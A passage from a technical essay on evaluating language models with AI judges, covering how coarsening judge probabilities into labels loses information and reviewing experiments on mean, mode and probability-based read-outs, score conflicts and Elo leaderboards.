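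| Ordinal | One of several ranges of belief | Stated costs for each answer and outcome | The range that contains the belief, if the ranges form a power diagram |
| Two quantiles | A range for a quantity | Interval score | The two ends of the central interval |
| Distributional | Probability of a yes/no event | Brier, log or spherical | The probability |
| Distributional | Probabilities of unordered classes | Brier, log or spherical | All the probabilities |
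| Distributional | Probabilities of ordered ratings | Ranked probability score | All the probabilities, with credit for near misses |
| Distributional | A curve over a quantity | CRPS | The whole curve |
| Distributional, with a soft label as outcome | Probability of "yes" | Brier or log | The expected soft label |

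## Theory: how much information a coarser report discards

A strictly proper score can also measure how much information coarsening discards. An analyst scores the full probabilities, replaces them with coarser ones, scores those, and takes the difference. By this measure, using only a handful of categories loses surprisingly little on average. But a label that barely changes the average score can still be badly wrong for a particular decision, and some questions can't be answered with any number of labels.

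### Rounding a calibrated probability

Suppose a developer sorts a calibrated forecaster's forecasts into bins and replaces each one with $m$, the average forecast in its bin. Stating $m$ instead of the true probability $q$ adds $(m-q)^2$ to the expected Brier score, which would otherwise be $q(1-q)$. The average of this addition over a bin is the variance of the forecasts in the bin. If a share $w_k$ of all forecasts falls in bin $k$, the total cost is

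$$\text{Brier}_{\text{rounded}} - \text{Brier}_{\text{full}} = \sum_k w_k \,\text{Var}(q \text{ within bin } k).$$

When the forecasts are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the unrounded score is $\int_0^1 q(1-q)\,dq = 1/6$. With $K$ equal bins, the variance of the forecasts within each bin is $1/(12K^2)$, so rounding worsens the score by a fraction $1/(2K^2)$. This fraction is 12.5% for two bins, 5.6% for three and 1.0% for seven.

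For evenly spread forecasts, unequal bins discard more information than the same number of equal bins. *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition* (Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe, 2008) mentions a seasonal forecasting system at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts that issued probabilities in seven categories, the widest running from 0.7 to 1. Those categories would worsen the Brier score of evenly spread forecasts by 2.0%, twice as much as seven equal ones.

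These figures apply only if the reader knows the average forecast behind each category. With two bins, "yes" means 75% and "no" means 25%. A reader who takes them to mean 100% and 0% gets a Brier score of 0.25 instead of 0.19, which is no better than stating 50% every time. Most of the accuracy lost with a hard label in this example comes from treating the label as certain.

The forecaster must also be calibrated within each bin, and if it isn't, rounding can help. Stephenson and colleagues work out the general case, in which rounding costs

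$$2\,\text{Cov}(q,y) - \text{Var}(q)$$

within each bin, where $y$ is the outcome. For a calibrated forecaster the covariance equals the variance, which gives the earlier result. But if an AI judge's choice between 0.72 and 0.78 is pure noise, the covariance is zero and rounding both to 0.75 improves the score. The break-even point comes when the frequency of the event rises by half a percentage point for each point added to the forecast. In Stephenson and colleagues' own example, 4,928 forecasts of sea surface temperature, the detail was worth keeping, since using very few bins worsened the score by up to 25%.

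A calibration check won't reveal the loss, because calibrated forecasts stay calibrated when a developer replaces each one with its bin's average. *Calibrating sufficiently* (Tasche, 2021) uses the term "grouping loss" for this gap between the information available and the information the calibrated probabilities use.

The size of the loss depends on the scoring rule. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) shows that strictly proper scores other than the Brier score also split into a part for calibration and a part for how well the forecasts separate cases, even for questions with more than two answers. Merging forecasts doesn't change the calibration part but worsens the other. Sorting evenly spread forecasts into two bins worsens both the Brier score and the log score by 12.5%, but the two scores diverge near zero. If half of a judge's forecasts are 0.1%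 and half are 1.9%, rounding them all to 1% worsens the Brier score by 0.8% and the log score by 9.8%. A developer who cares about rare disasters therefore needs finer categories at the bottom of the scale than in the middle.

### Splitting a bell curve in two

For a calibrated forecaster, the Brier score equals $\bar y(1-\bar y)$ minus the variance of the forecasts, where $\bar y$ is the overall frequency of the event. This is a special case of a decomposition that *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) derives for a finite number of bins. The variance left after coarsening is therefore a natural measure of how much information remains. It can also be used for scores that aren't probabilities, such as a reward model's.

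Suppose the scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a developer records only whether each response is above or below the median. The average score is $\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80$ in the upper half and −0.80 in the lower half. Replacing every score with the average for its half reduces the variance from 1 to $2/\pi \approx 0.64$. If user satisfaction rises linearly with the score, the label explains 64% as much of the variation in satisfaction as the score does. When the relationship is weak, a developer needs about 157 labels to detect it as reliably as with 100 scores.

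In *The Cost of Dichotomization*, Cohen (1983) compared the statistical power lost by splitting one of two related variables at its mean to throwing away 38% of the cases. Splitting both variables at their means leaves about 40% of the variance explained before the splits, which Cohen compared to throwing away 60% of the cases.

More categories help quickly. The next table shows the share of the variance that survives when every category contains the same number of cases.

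| Categories | Evenly spread probabilities | Bell-shaped scores |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 64% |
| 3 | 89% | 79% |
| 5 | 96% | 90% |
| 7 | 98% | 93% |

A five-point scale can keep most of the information if judges use all five points about equally often. A judge that gives nearly everything a 4 is in effect using a much shorter scale.

The amount of information a two-way label keeps also depends on where the cut falls. Herschtal (2023), in *The effect of dichotomization of skewed adjustment covariates*, studied this in clinical trials, where researchers often split age or body mass index into two groups. For a bell curve, a single cut keeps more than 60% of the variance only if it falls between about the 35th and 65th percentiles. For strongly skewed data, the best cut is near the 67th percentile. Cuts for labeling harmful content are usually much further from the middle, because most content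 is harmless. By the same formula, a label that marks the top 10% of a bell curve keeps 34% of the variance, and one that marks the top 1% keeps 7%.

The 64% figure assumes a bell curve and a straight-line relationship. In *The stupidity, the criminal vandalism, the wanton destruction of information* (2026), an online discussion of such splits, one participant explains that the raw scores need not follow a bell curve, as long as some transformation, such as taking logarithms, produces one with equal variance in the groups being compared. The participant adds that a test using only the rank order of the scores is still about 95% as efficient as one using the scores themselves. Rank order therefore keeps nearly all the information needed for this purpose, and the loss comes from having only two groups. The straight-line assumption matters more, because if users are satisfied with every response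 above some threshold and dissatisfied with the rest, a label that splits the scores at exactly that threshold loses no information about satisfaction.

### What a label costs a decision

Consider a platform for which letting a harmful comment through costs 20 and blocking a harmless one costs 1. If a comment has probability $p$ of being harmful, letting it through has an expected cost of $20p$ and blocking it has an expected cost of $1-p$. The platform should block when

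$$20p > 1-p, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \tfrac{1}{21} \approx 0.048.$$

At a probability of 0.30, the expected loss is 6 if the platform publishes the comment and 0.70 if it blocks it. At 0.02, the expected losses are 0.40 and 0.98. The platform should block the first comment and publish the second, but a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 labels both "benign".

Suppose 95% of the "benign" comments have a probability of 0.02 and the other 5% have a probability of 0.30. If the platform sees only the label, the average probability is 0.034, so its best policy is to publish them all, with an average loss of 0.68 per comment. If it sees the probabilities, it can block the riskier 5% and reduce the average loss to about 0.42. Knowing exactly what the label means doesn't give the platform this improvement, because it still can't tell which comments are riskier.

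The statistician David Blackwell showed when one source of information is better than another for every possible decision. Garbling a report means passing it through a process that doesn't depend on the truth, such as rounding it, adding random noise or deleting part of it. In *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), Blackwell proved that anyone with the original report can achieve any expected losses that are achievable with the garbled one, because they can do the garbling themselves. He also proved the converse for questions with two possible truths, such as harmful or harmless. If one report is at least as good as another for every set of actions and losses, the second must be equivalent to a garbled version of the first. In *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953), he removed a restriction to finitely many outcomes from the wider theory.

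DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, applied the result to weather forecasters. If one calibrated forecaster's reports are a garbled version of another's, the garbled reports score no better under any proper scoring rule. Many pairs of forecasters are not related in this way, and in those cases different users can reasonably prefer different forecasters.

When probabilities are evenly spread, a label that splits them at 0.5 worsens the Brier score by 12.5%, and one that splits them at 0.048 worsens it by 43%. Yet for the platform with costs of 20 and 1, the second label leads to the same decisions as the full probability, because the platform only needs to know which side of 0.048 a comment falls on. The first label has the better Brier score because the score gives equal weight to every possible cut-off, while this platform uses only one.

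A label set at the user's own threshold is the clearest case of coarsening that does no harm. This holds only if the developer knows how bad each kind of error is when setting the threshold, if that is the same for every comment and doesn't change later, and if nobody will combine the label with other evidence.

Blackwell's theorem assumes that the person using a report knows how it relates to the truth and makes the best possible use of it. A moderator who reads "30%" as "probably fine" may well make better decisions with a label from someone who has worked out how harmful each kind of mistake would be.

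### Adding up several judgments

The discarded information can matter more when developers combine judgments. Suppose three AI judges give probabilities of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.05 that a response is harmful. If each judge reports only "yes" or "no", "yes" wins by two votes to one, but the mean probability is 0.38, which favors "no". The labels omit how confident each judge was, so two nearly undecided judges outvote one that is nearly certain.

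The mean isn't necessarily the right probability either. DeGroot and Fienberg point out that averaging two calibrated forecasters can produce an uncalibrated one. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, one forecaster might always know whether it will rain, and another might say 30% every morning. Their average is 65% on every rainy day and 15% on every dry day, although the true frequencies are 100% and 0%. If the three AI judges had independent evidence and had each started from even odds, the correct method would be to multiply their odds:

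$$\frac{0.55}{0.45} \times \frac{0.55}{0.45} \times \frac{0.05}{0.95} \approx 0.079,$$

which is a probability of about 7%. Language models trained on similar data probably share many of their errors, so independence is a strong assumption.

A majority vote limits how far one faulty judge can move the result, which is useful if the third judge misread the question and its 0.05 is worthless. The median of the three probabilities, 0.55, offers the same protection, and a developer who stores the probabilities can still use it.

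Rounding errors also add up across items. If each of 100 comments has a 30% chance of being toxic, we expect about 30 toxic comments, but a threshold of 0.5 labels none of them toxic. Similarly, suppose a judge gives model A a 60% chance of being better than model B on each of 100 prompts. If only the verdicts are recorded, A wins all 100, and a larger gap between the models' Bradley-Terry scores always fits that record better. A 60% chance corresponds to a gap of 0.41.

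Kargi and Salinas (2026), in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, found a milder form of this distortion when they compared eight AI judges with human voters. They used Elo ratings, which are Bradley-Terry scores rescaled so that a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. With hard win, tie and loss labels, the judges mostly put the models in the right order, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.98. But the ratings were off by an average of 27 to 63 points, depending on the judge, and tended to be too low for weak models and too high for strong ones. Kargi and Salinas attribute this mainly to the labels, which record a 9-to-8 win and an 8-to-2 win the same way.

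### What a list of winners cannot show

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) argues that knowing which model won each comparison is often not enough even to tell which model is better overall, because that also depends on how much each win matters. In the paper's example, model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, while model B is slightly better on two others. Model B wins two of the three comparisons, but if the medical correction is worth 100 and each of the other improvements is worth 0.2, model A is far better.

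The proof needs only two models and two prompts. Model 1 gives the better response to the first prompt, and model 2 gives the better response to the second. One developer cares more about the first prompt and so prefers model 1 overall, while another cares more about the second and prefers model 2. Both agree on which response is better for each prompt, so they produce the same data. Any training method that uses only those data must choose the same model for both developers, and that choice will be wrong for one of them. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind doesn't help, because the two developers would agree on those as well.

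Reward models use the Bradley-Terry formula to turn the frequency of wins into a gap between scores. Whitfill and Slocum argue that this gap doesn't capture how much people care, because the frequency measures how consistently they prefer a response. Nearly everyone prefers text without an obvious spelling mistake and safe medical advice over dangerous advice, so both comparisons would produce win rates near 100% and similar gaps. Preference datasets also usually contain only one comparison of any two responses, so the model has to estimate the frequency by generalizing from similar cases.

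Their remedy is to ask raters how much they would pay to get the better response instead of the worse one. They prove that, with enough data, training on these amounts always finds the preferred model. The proof assumes that the developer's preferences are consistent enough for a single utility function to represent them, that a dollar is always worth the same, and that the data cover every prompt and response. It also assumes that the amounts are accurate, though the raters in their experiments never paid anything.

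A test of the idea used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so that a rater could also say which model was better overall. Training on the stated amounts favored the rater's preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, and training on wins alone did so in 83%. The theorem shows that wins alone can't guarantee the right model, but this result suggests that they still usually lead to it, at least in small cases like these. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, training on amounts favored the rater's choice 92% of the time, and training on wins did so 33% of the time.

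In a larger experiment, they fine-tuned a language model on each kind of data. The two versions produced the preferred response about equally often (51.6% with amounts and 51.1% with wins). When each comparison was weighted by the amount raters would pay, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%. On purely stylistic differences, the model trained on wins did better (66.7% to 55.6%). One would expect this trade-off if the amounts shifted training effort toward the differences raters considered important.

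The impossibility result applies to comparisons made one prompt at a time. A developer could instead ask, "Would you rather correct this medical error or these two spelling mistakes?" The answer is still binary, but it can contain information about magnitude because it shows how the rater weighs one prompt against another.

### Ranking models with an unreliable judge

Whitfill and Slocum's theorem assumes the recorded preferences are correct. But AI judges make errors, and developers often lack correct answers to check them against. In *Judging LLMs on a Simplex*, Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025) find that, given unlimited data, a judge's scores alone are enough to rank models when there are two scoring levels, under mild assumptions, but not in general when there are three or more.

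With two levels, each answer is truly right or wrong, and the judge either passes or fails it. Let $\pi$ be the share of a model's answers that are right, $a$ the chance that the judge passes a right answer, and $b$ the chance that it passes a wrong one. The share of answers that pass is

$$\gamma = \pi a + (1-\pi)b.$$

If the judge's pass rates for right answers ($a$) and wrong answers ($b$) are the same for every model, and $a$ is larger than $b$, then a model with a larger share of right answers ($\pi$) also has a higher overall pass rate ($\gamma$). For example, suppose a judge passes 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. A model with 60% right answers gets a pass rate of 60%, and a model with 50% gets 55%. A developer who doesn't know the judge's error rates can't work out each model's share of right answers from these pass rates, but can still rank the models correctly. If the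 judges are also competing models and may favor their own answers, the developer can still recover the order without using any judge's scores of itself, as long as there are at least two judges and four models.

With three levels, the judge has six unknown error rates instead of two, and these can change how models rank. For example, two models' answers might get the following grades.

| | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 | Mean |
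|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, grades from the judge | 36% | 24% | 40% | 2.04 |
| Model B, grades from the judge | 20% | 60% | 20% | 2.00 |
| Model A, true grades if the judge is too strict | 30% | 30% | 40% | 2.10 |
| Model B, true grades if the judge is too strict | 5% | 75% | 20% | 2.15 |

If the judge makes no errors, model A is better. But if the true grades are those in the last two rows, a judge that gives a 1 to one in five answers that deserve a 2 would produce the same grades, and model B is better. The error lowers model B's grades more because more of its answers deserve a 2. The judge treats both models alike in either case, so more grades from this judge won't show which model is better.

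Vossler and colleagues prove that such pairs exist for any scale with three or more levels. But if two models' grades are very different, no plausible set of errors reverses their order, and if one judge has graded many varied models consistently, fewer sets of errors fit all the data. A developer may also be able to rule out some sets of errors from prior knowledge, for instance that the judge rarely confuses the top and bottom grades. When Vossler and colleagues varied their assumptions about the judge on three benchmarks with more than two levels, the rankings stayed stable on two and changed noticeably only on Omni-MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems.

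This result is compatible with Whitfill and Slocum's, although theirs favors more detail and this one seems to favor less, because the two leave different things unknown. Whitfill and Slocum assume that we know which response is better but not how much each difference matters. Vossler and colleagues settle how much everything matters by counting every question equally and treating the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 2 to 3. What they leave unknown is how often the judge is wrong. Their positive result for two levels therefore ranks models by their share of right answers. If one of the questions concerns a dangerous drug interaction and the rest concern spelling, that ranking can be correct and still put the worse model first.

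The result also doesn't mean that developers should merge three grades into two. In the table, model B wins by 80% to 64% if grades 2 and 3 both count as a pass, but model A wins by 40% to 20% if only grade 3 does. Ranking the models is easier with two grades because the question is simpler, but someone still has to choose which grades count as a pass. A developer who keeps all three can compare the models either way later, in line with Blackwell's theorem.

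The two problems also require different data. A sample of answers graded by experts would let a developer estimate the judge's error rates and decide between models A and B. It would not show how much a medical error matters compared with a spelling mistake. That depends on what the developer or the users value, so someone has to ask them.

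## Experiments that read the same AI judge in different ways

We know from theory that a label can hide something important, but we need measurements to find out how often it does. The cleanest method is to run a judge once, keep its probabilities, and apply several read-out rules to them. The judge, prompt and responses stay the same, so any difference between the results comes from the read-out. Some experiments also change the prompt, for instance by asking for a score out of 99 instead of 9, which may change the judge's probabilities too.

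### The mean against the mode

Wang, Zhang and Choi compared read-outs for four judges from 2024. These were GPT-4o and three much smaller open models, one of which, Prometheus-2-7B, was trained specifically to evaluate text. Each judge rated responses from 1 to 9. The responses came from 2,985 pairs in RewardBench and 1,132 pairs in MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations. All the human raters had agreed on each of the MT-Bench pairs. A read-out got one point for scoring the preferred response higher, half a point for a tie and nothing for scoring it lower. The table gives the percentage accuracy on RewardBench when the judge scored one response at a time.

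| Judge | Mode, with written explanation | Mean, with written explanation | Mode, score only | Mean, score only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1 | 87.4 | 84.0 | 88.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6 | 72.7 | 72.2 | 79.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 60.4 | 63.8 | 62.7 | 72.1 |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 64.3 | 64.6 | 66.0 | 75.2 |

Across all prompt formats and sets of questions, the mean was more accurate than the mode in 92 of 120 cases. The cases share judges and questions, so they amount to far fewer than 120 independent tests. When the judges scored one response at a time, the gains were especially large on mathematics and code, where Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 64.8% to 81.9% without an explanation. When the judges saw both responses at once and only had to name the better one, GPT-4o improved little (89.7% to 90.5%), but Llama-3.1-8B rose from 58.9% to 68.6%.

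The mode had its largest advantage over the mean where the judge did worse than chance. On RewardBench's hardest chat questions, Mistral-7B scored 51.0% with the mode and 39.3% with the mean when it explained its judgment before naming the better response. The judge saw each pair in both orders, and if it named a different response each time, the mode recorded a tie worth half a point. A score so close to 50% suggests that this happened on most pairs. The mean broke those ties, usually in favor of the worse response.

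### Ties that the read-out creates

Responses A and B from the opening example have means of 4.45 and 2.65 but the same mode, so a developer who compares modes would record a tie.

Such ties were common in the experiments. With scores from 1 to 9 and no written explanation, the mode produced a tie on 17% of RewardBench pairs for GPT-4o and on 35% for Llama-3.1-8B. On those same pairs the mean picked the right response 72% and 69% of the time. Since a tie is worth half a point, the mean should gain about

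$$0.17 \times (72 - 50) \approx 3.7 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.35 \times (69 - 50) \approx 6.7$$

percentage points. The actual gains were 4.0 and 7.1. On pairs where the mode did pick a winner, the two read-outs were equally accurate to within 0.2 points. Nearly all of the mode's disadvantage therefore comes from ties.

A tie is not always a mistake, because two responses can be equally good, but both test sets leave such pairs out and so penalize every tie. When the mode ties two responses, the judge's own probabilities still identify the better one about 70% of the time, so the mode would be a poor way to find equally good responses. Ties are a more severe problem with yes/no verdicts. *Auditing the Judge* leaves the sampled verdict out of its main comparisons because so many responses share the same verdict that it can hardly rank them.

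The full distributions can also show how confident the judge is in a comparison. In one method, Wang, Zhang and Choi measured this as the probability that a score drawn at random from the first response's distribution is higher than one drawn from the second's, counting ties as half. This improved GPT-4o's Brier score on RewardBench from 0.118 with the mode to 0.096, and Llama-3.1-8B's from 0.192 to 0.161. Confidence estimates can improve even when accuracy doesn't. When GPT-4o ranked six MT-Bench responses in a single answer, a read-out based on its probabilities was slightly less accurate than the written list (85.9% against 86.8%) but had a lower squared error (0.133 against 0.168).

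### Finer scales

A developer who needs whole-number scores can reduce ties by asking for a finer scale, but this works only for some read-outs. When Wang, Zhang and Choi asked GPT-4o for scores from 1 to 99, ties in the mean rounded to the nearest whole number fell from 16% of pairs to 3%, and accuracy rose from 85.2% to 86.5%. With the mode, ties rose from 17% to 20% and accuracy fell from 84.0% to 81.7%. The unrounded mean, which already had few ties, fell in accuracy from 88.0% to 86.7%.

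The mode does badly on fine scales partly because language models give round numbers more probability. On MT-Bench, GPT-4o gave an average probability of 3.6% to each multiple of five and 0.2% to each number next to one, so its most probable score is almost always one of about twenty values, however many the prompt allows. Another reason is that the mode can depend on how finely the scale is divided. Suppose a judge's probabilities form a tall, narrow peak near 90 and a broad, low hump around 40. The mode is near 90 on the fine scale, but a coarser scale may put more total probability into a step near 40, which then becomes the mode. Wang, Zhang and Choi prove that merging a fine scale into a coarse one can move the mode by any distance, while it moves the median by at most half a step and the rounded mean by at most one step.

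Their proof assumes that the judge has the same opinion on both scales. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, tested that assumption with newer judges, mainly GPT-5-mini. They had the judges score the same answers on thirteen numerical scales, then converted the scores to a range of 0 to 100. Switching from a 0-to-5 scale to another scale moved 14.2% of scores by more than 10 points. Shifts this large were more common on tasks that call for qualitative judgment (19.9%) than on tasks with a checkable answer (11.8%).

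Unusual scales had much larger effects. A scale from 6 to 7 moved 16.0% of scores by more than 10 points, and a scale from 6.2 to 7.2 moved 81.5%. This may be because the judge still gives an excellent answer a 7, which is only 80% of the way up the second scale. Kim and colleagues compared the judges' written scores, so their results don't show whether the mean of the probabilities would have been steadier.

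### Read-outs that count the risk of a bad answer

The mean treats a gamble and a reliably mediocre response alike if their averages match. Wang, Zhang and Choi tried two read-outs that don't. One reports the 1st percentile, so that even a 1% chance of a low score pulls the result down to that score. The other starts from the mean $\mu$ and subtracts a measure of how far the score might fall below it:

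$$\mu - \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\mu - S,\, 0)^2\big]},$$

where $S$ is a score drawn from the judge's distribution. Response B from the opening example, with a 55% chance of a 4 and a 45% chance of a 1, has a mean of 2.65 and a risk-adjusted score of 1.54. The mediocre response D has the same mean, but its adjusted score is 2.27.

On preference data the adjustment made little difference. It raised accuracy on RewardBench from 88.0% to 88.4% for GPT-4o and from 79.3% to 79.9% for Llama-3.1-8B. The 1st percentile was more useful as a replacement for other whole-number read-outs. For Llama-3.1-8B on MT-Bench, it reached 79.2% accuracy, compared with 73.9% for the median and 71.9% for the mode, though for GPT-4o the three were within one point. These tests measure how often the judge picks the response people preferred. They don't measure how well a cautious read-out keeps terrible answers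 away from users, which is the better reason to use one.

### How written reasoning narrows the distribution

Developers often ask a judge to write an explanation before giving a score, hoping for a more careful judgment. In the table above, dropping the explanation raised the mean's accuracy by 6.5 points on average, but the mode's by only 1.4. The explanation had narrowed the distribution, as described earlier for GPT-4o, leaving less information for the mean to capture. With an explanation, the standard deviation for Llama-3.1-8B fell from 10% of the scale to 6%.

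A judge that writes an explanation $r$ and then a score $S$ has two sources of spread:

$$\operatorname{Var}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(S \mid r)\big] + \operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[S \mid r]\big).$$

The first term is the doubt that remains after the judge has written its explanation. The second is the variation between explanations. If a judge notices an arithmetic error in half of its possible explanations and gives a 3, but misses it in the other half and gives an 8, it looks certain after any single explanation even though its overall judgment is evenly split. A developer could recover the split by sampling many explanations and averaging the resulting distributions, which Wang, Zhang and Choi did not try.

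They also tested only short explanations, with one prompt for each format. The explanations did help small models compare two responses directly. Without an explanation, Prometheus-2-7B's accuracy at naming the better response on MT-Bench dropped from 75.4% to 33.4%. On the same task, removing the explanation helped GPT-4o on RewardBench and hurt it slightly on MT-Bench. A judge that needs to reason before comparing two answers evidently gains more from the reasoning than it loses from the reduced spread of its judgments.

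*On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) reports a similar result for scoring with a larger open model, OLMo2-32B. The model's scores matched human ratings better when it gave the score before the explanation. Since the researchers needed only the score, they could stop the model after 10 tokens instead of about 150.

Many newer models reason before every answer, and developers cannot turn this off. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models as judges, limited responses to ten tokens in one condition. Models that always reason used all ten on reasoning and never reached a verdict. With such a judge, a developer can read the probabilities only after the reasoning, which may already have removed much of their spread.

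### Judges that contradict themselves

The mean can still help when judges explain themselves before scoring, as they did in the experiments Wang, Song and colleagues report in *TrustJudge*. In one of the paper's examples, a judge still gave a 62% chance to a score of 3 and 38% to a 4 after writing its explanation. The theorem described earlier proves only that different distributions can share a mode, and the experiments measure how often judges' answers conflict as a result.

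One kind of conflict is between a judge's scores and its direct comparisons. A judge might give response A a 4 and response B a 3, but pick B when comparing the two directly. The paper also counts a conflict if the scores are equal but the judge picks a winner, or if the scores differ but the judge calls a tie. When Llama-3.1-70B scored responses in whole numbers from 1 to 5, 23.3% of pairs had such a conflict.

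*TrustJudge* reduced the conflicts to 14.9% with two changes. The judge scores on a 100-point scale, and the final score is the mean, converted back to the original range. A separate test, with somewhat different final figures, shows how much each change contributes.

| Judge | Whole numbers, 1 to 5 | Mean, same scale | Mean, 100-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.7% | 26.1% | 24.5% |
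| Llama-3.1-70B | 23.3% | 17.1% | 17.9% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 24.4% | 24.0% | 22.1% |
| GPT-4o | 28.0% | 25.5% | 24.0% |

Only the step from the first column to the second changes just the way the judge's output is read. That step accounts for most of the improvement in three of the four judges. Part of its effect comes from how a conflict is defined, because equal scores count as a conflict whenever the judge picks a winner, and mean scores are rarely equal.

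The printed formula is also odd in that it applies the exponential function to the probabilities instead of the logits, which would turn a 5 given with complete certainty on a five-point scale into about 3.5. This would pull scores toward the middle but mostly preserve their order, so it should have little effect on the number of conflicts, though it could distort the scores themselves.

In a smaller test across eight kinds of task and three judges, using the mean lowered the average conflict rate from 23.3% to 20.6%, but it raised the rate for Qwen2.5-7B on writing tasks from 21.0% to 30.0%.

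The other kind of conflict is between comparisons. A judge may rank A above B and B above C, but not A above C, or it may rate A equal to B and B equal to C but still rank A above C. Most of the contradictions that Wang, Song and colleagues found involve ties, and many ties come from the way developers correct for position. A common method is to show the pair in both orders and record a tie if the verdicts disagree. Suppose the judge gives A 70%, B 20% and a tie 10% when A comes first, and A 35%, B 50% and a tie 15% when B comes first. The verdicts are A and B, so the developer records a tie. If the developer adds the probabilities before choosing, A wins with 1.05, against 0.70 for B and 0.25 for a tie.

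Adding the probabilities from both orders before choosing a label cut the share of five-response groups with at least one contradiction from 15.2% to 4.4% for Llama-3.1-70B and from 24.3% to 6.0% for GPT-4o. The result is still a single hard label, but there are fewer contradictions because the probabilities are kept until both orders have been judged.

Wang, Zhang and Choi tested Llama-3.1-8B on RewardBench, letting it answer "better", "worse" or "equal". Combining its results from the two response orders before taking the mode raised accuracy from 56.7% to 73.1%. But it also raised the squared error from 0.240 to 0.265, because the mode now named a definite winner in cases where the judge's two answers had disagreed. Taking the mean instead gave the same accuracy of about 73% and a lower squared error, between 0.207 and 0.222.

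A judge can be consistent without being accurate. One that always preferred the longer response, for example, would never contradict itself. In *TrustJudge*, adding the probabilities raised the share of comparisons that matched the reference verdict from 80.4% to 81.6% for Llama-3.1-70B and from 78.7% to 81.5% for GPT-4o, with every tie counted as wrong. The method's five-point scores were closer to the reference than the original scores in about half of cases (45% to 57%, depending on the judge). The method makes judges much more consistent and, on this evidence, slightly more accurate.

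*TrustJudge* also includes a reasoning model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. Its scores and comparisons conflicted on 58.8% of pairs, about twice as often as those of the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B. Wang, Song and colleagues suspect that training on mathematics had damaged the model's ability to judge. The new read-out reduced conflicts here too, to 49.3%, but one small model from early 2025 is weak evidence about the reasoning models that developers use as judges now.

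### From verdicts to a leaderboard

Developers often care less about single verdicts than about the model rankings that many verdicts produce. Kargi and Salinas studied these rankings with LMArena 100K, a public collection of human votes on pairs of responses from 55 models. They had eight judges, including DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B, each evaluate about 25,000 of these pairs. The judges scored both responses from 1 to 10 on six criteria, such as factuality and clarity. Averaging the score differences over the six criteria and both presentation orders gives a gap, $s$, which is positive if the judge scored the first response higher. This read-out uses the scores the judge writes, so it needs no token probabilities.

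The usual method keeps only the sign of $s$, recording a win, a loss or a tie, and also records a tie if the winner changes with the order. Kargi and Salinas call the resulting ratings Hard-Elo. Their alternative, Soft-Elo, converts the gap into a probability that a human would prefer the first response:

$$\tilde y = \sigma(\beta s).$$

The number $\beta$, which they call a temperature, determines how quickly the probability rises with the gap. They fit it to human votes that have a winner, excluding votes on the model whose rating they want to estimate. The fitted values ranged from 0.36 to 0.60. With $\beta = 0.5$, a response that wins by 9 to 8 has a 62% chance of being the human's choice, and one that wins by 8 to 2 has a 95% chance. The size of the gap does help predict the human's choice, since judges and humans picked the same winner 53% of the time when the gap was small and 85%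 of the time when it was above 4.

The last step is an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit. It finds the ratings $\theta$ that maximize

$$\sum \Big[\tilde y \,\log \sigma(\theta_i - \theta_j) + (1 - \tilde y)\,\log\big(1 - \sigma(\theta_i - \theta_j)\big)\Big]$$

over all comparisons between models $i$ and $j$, minus a small penalty on extreme ratings. Hard-Elo uses the same formula with 1, 0.5 or 0 in place of $\tilde y$.

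Averaged over the judges, the gap between a model's rating from the judge and its rating from human votes fell from 45.9 to 17.9 Elo points. A 46-point error makes an evenly matched model look like a 57% favorite, and an 18-point error makes it look like a 53% favorite. Among the judges, the reduction in error ranged from 39% for Qwen3-32B, which started with the smallest error, to 73% for DeepSeek-V3.2, which started with the largest. The order of the rated models hardly changed, with rank correlations shifting by at most 0.012.

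Smaller errors also allow narrower intervals around the judge's ratings. Kargi and Salinas measured the judge's errors on 27 models with known human ratings and made the intervals wide enough to cover about 90% of such errors. They then tested the intervals on the other 28 models. With hard labels, the typical interval was 132 to 261 points wide, depending on the judge, which is too wide to separate most competing models. Soft labels reduced the widths by 39% to 70%, and the intervals still contained the human rating at least 92% of the time.

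### Why the scale suffers more than the order

Suppose humans prefer model A to model B in 65% of votes, a lead of 108 Elo points. Human votes vary with the voter's taste and attention, whereas a judge that averages six criteria over two answer orders may pick A on 80% of the prompts, often by a small margin. If the developer records each verdict as a full win, the Bradley-Terry formula turns 80% into a lead of 241 points. The same happens to every pair of models, so the gaps on the leaderboard widen, but the ranking stays the same as long as the judge's win rate rises with the human one.

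More data would not correct this, because the formula fits the 80% accurately. With 200 comparisons per model, the typical error was still about 47 points for Hard-Elo and 19 for Soft-Elo.

Kargi and Salinas blame the information that hard labels leave out, but one of their checks suggests a simpler cause. They gave the judge's winner the same probability in every comparison, regardless of the gap, and measured the average error across the eight judges.

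| Probability recorded for the judge's winner | Average error (Elo points) |
|---|---|
| 100% (hard label) | 45.8 |
| 95% | 35.4 |
| 85% | 19.5 |
| 75% | 17.5 |
| 65% | 27.0 |
| 55% | 40.9 |
| Depends on the gap (Soft-Elo) | 17.8 |

A fixed 75% does as well as the probabilities based on the gap, although it contains no more information than the hard label. Anyone could convert one into the other. So most of the damage to the scale comes from treating each verdict as certain, as with the two-bin forecasts in the previous section. In the example with models A and B, recording each verdict as 75% gives A an average of

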